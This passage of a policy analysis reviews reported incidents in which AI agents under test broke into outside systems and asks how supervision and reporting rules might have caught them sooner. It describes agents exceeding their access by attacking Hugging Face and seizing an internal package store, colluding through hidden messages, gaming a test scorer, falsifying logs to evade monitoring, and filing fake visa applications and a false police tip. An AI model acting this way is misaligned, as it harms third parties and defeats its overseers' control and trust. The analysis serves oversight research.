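| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 10 days |
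| Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three breaches | 12–17 weeks | Unknown | 13–17 weeks |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | 26–35 weeks | Unknown | 32–36 weeks |
| Visa application in May | 16–22 weeks | 8–17 days | 19–23 weeks |
| Visa applications in August | 3–9 weeks | 8–17 days | 6–10 weeks |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 83 days |

Most of the delay came before the developer knew what its agents had done. The Philadelphia police were not told about the false tip for 81 days, and Anthropic was unaware of it for the first 72. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by only six days.

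### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Those on duty advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal store of software packages. OpenAI took the store offline, told its maker about the flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July.

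Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The two companies compared their evidence on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

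OpenAI concedes some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see at the time why the agents' messages mattered.

This is the clearest case in which continuing supervision might have helped. An official who read OpenAI's security alerts every week would have known by 6 July that agents had taken control of an internal system, and could have asked why the tests were about to resume. But the official might have accepted OpenAI's repairs as sufficient, as its own staff did. A fixed trigger would have depended less on anyone's insight. For example, a rule could have kept such tests switched off after a break-in until a named executive signed a statement that they were safe. That rule would have applied on 5 July, six days before the attack, and would have briefly delayed some tests.

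Officials could also have connected the two companies sooner. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. A supervisor that received Hugging Face's report on 16 July could have asked each of the five leading developers whether its agents were responsible, which might have saved up to four days. By then the attack was over, but agents were still active inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

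The missing dates make it harder to draw conclusions about the Medicare portal. An official who learned in May that OpenAI's agents were getting online could have asked which outside systems they had reached, but the answer would have depended on OpenAI's logs, which may not be reliable. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported on a study by the security firm Asymmetric Security, which found that OpenAI agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites.

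### How Anthropic found its own cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real organisations, four of them involving the same organisation (Willison, 2026). The earliest of the six dated from April. Anthropic said that neither it nor its testing partner had known that the test machines were connected to the internet.

The search missed a batch of records. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic found them in August while compiling material for METR's investigation of the first three breaches. They included records of a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the investigation helped to uncover a further case.

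A supervisor who only read Anthropic's documents would probably have found none of this, because the company mistakenly believed the tests were offline and its documents would have contained the same error. If an official who dealt with several developers had heard about the problem at OpenAI on 27 June and asked every developer to search its logs, Anthropic might have found its cases about three weeks earlier, since it found the first three within days of starting to look. Anthropic also says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and an official could have asked whether the company had any.

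Anthropic found the visa applications when it widened its search to less serious cases. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. (PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025, but MeriTalk and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* date them to 2026.) Anthropic described one case, without naming the agency, in which a model couldn't use a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. The Philadelphia tip was an invented sighting in an unsolved murder case, and the police website's spam filter stopped it before detectives saw it.

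If the 2026 dates are right, 19 of the 20 applications came after Anthropic had publicly admitted that its models had reached real systems. Anthropic had already cut off live internet access for its cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk tests, but not for the rest. On 31 July a supervisor could have asked, "Which of your other tests can reach live websites?" The question looks obvious mainly in hindsight, but bank examiners ask this kind of follow-up question after a company reports a failure in one department.

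### Whether any reporting rule applied

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. The attack on Hugging Face killed or injured nobody, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident did not apply. The closest match is the part about a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Outside investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of their activity records, and ExploitGym tests hacking skill rather than honesty. OpenAI could answer that the falsification was small in scale and did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

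If SB 53 did apply, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to file a report. The deadline was 4 August if the 15 days ran from 20 July, or 20 July if they ran from 5 July, when staff found the break-in. California keeps such reports confidential, so it is unknown whether OpenAI filed one.

The European code of practice gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI would have had until 25 July and Anthropic until 31 July at the latest. However, the Commission couldn't enforce the underlying duty until 2 August, and the Act may not cover tests of unreleased models. Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports but did not say when, so it is unclear whether they met the deadlines.

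The visa applications and the police tip did little damage, and neither set of rules clearly covered them. They were still useful as warnings because they showed models treating real government websites as part of an exercise. Lowering the reporting threshold to include every such case could overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports. A supervisor could instead ask developers for a monthly list of minor cases and follow up on the few that look new.

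In the Medicare portal incident, any duty to report in Australia would probably depend on whether the agent accessed people's records. SB 53 would be unlikely to apply unless somebody was hurt.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

On 26 August, three outsiders published their own account of the Hugging Face attack, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, though OpenAI had originally offered them two.

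They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The investigators could read:

- the messages and files from the agents' main message board
- about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions, with their unedited reasoning
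- further data that they requested and OpenAI agreed to provide

They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model behind most of the attack, so they could not run it, nor could they search OpenAI's systems themselves. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

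On the first two visits, the investigators had the records of only about 285 agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much broader one. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have seen only about a fifth of the records.

To finish in six days, three people would each have had to read about 72 records a day, and many records ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words). A record of three million tokens is roughly two million words, which would take more than three working weeks to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR says these agents made errors that the team missed for some time, and that one invented differences between two sets of data. According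 to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

The agents that did the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. It also worried that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, which could make their conduct look more innocent.

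OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's systems, the quality of its safeguards or its response. They therefore did not examine the decision to let the test continue on 27 June, which a supervisor would probably want to ask about first.

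OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of its scope and terms. METR said the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also admitted that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its findings. An official with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

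### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Employees knew things that the investigators had no time or permission to find out. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people. The press named them as the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, who was the company's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. The company dismissed all three a week later.

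Korbak says OpenAI told him only that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies leaking intellectual property, and the researchers' letter says he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three had been raising concerns about new designs that could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

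OpenAI says it did not dismiss the three researchers for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It has not said publicly what they shared.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because disappearing messages could indicate a deliberate leak or employees who feared retaliation for a conversation they thought proper. The two accounts may also be partly compatible. A model's design affects whether anyone can monitor its reasoning, so a researcher could disclose more than the company allows while trying to explain a real danger.

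Whatever the truth, other employees may now say less to evaluators. SB 53 offers them little help because it does not protect people who give information to METR. Employees could speak more safely to a supervisor with a legal right to interview them, provided the law also barred companies from punishing them for what they said.

Private evaluators could reduce the danger by agreeing with the developer in writing, before they start, on what its staff may discuss. Anthropic's agreement for METR's investigation of its breaches explicitly allowed employees to share confidential information. Such an agreement would protect a careful employee from being accused of breaking an unwritten limit, though it wouldn't help with subjects the company had excluded.

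### What changed, and who asked for it

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and ended all training and use of the unreleased model on 25 July. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems and promised to monitor agents' reasoning more closely and handle incidents more centrally. No statute on frontier AI gave an American official the power to order any of these steps. The pressure to act came mainly from public embarrassment and the risk of another attack.

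Anthropic's changes came in stages. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and brought in METR for an initial eight weeks. After finding the visa applications, it cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic presented this as its own decision, and Clayton's instructions came only after it had reported the incidents.

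Within a day of Anthropic's call to the State Department, the government demanded reports from the whole industry. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) broke the news on 9 October. The task force declared that notification was "not optional", but its statement named no penalty for a company that failed to report, as RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* points out. The European Commission sent detailed questions to both companies four weeks later.

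Any mandatory deadline the task force proposes would be more useful if developers also had to search the records of every agent test, within a week of the test, for contact with real systems. With that search and a 72-hour deadline for notice, the Philadelphia police could have heard about the false tip by 28 July, ten days after the model sent it. An official could check whether a company had run the search, but would need to test samples to learn whether it worked. Anthropic's own search in July covered 141,006 runs and still missed a batch that contained a break-in.
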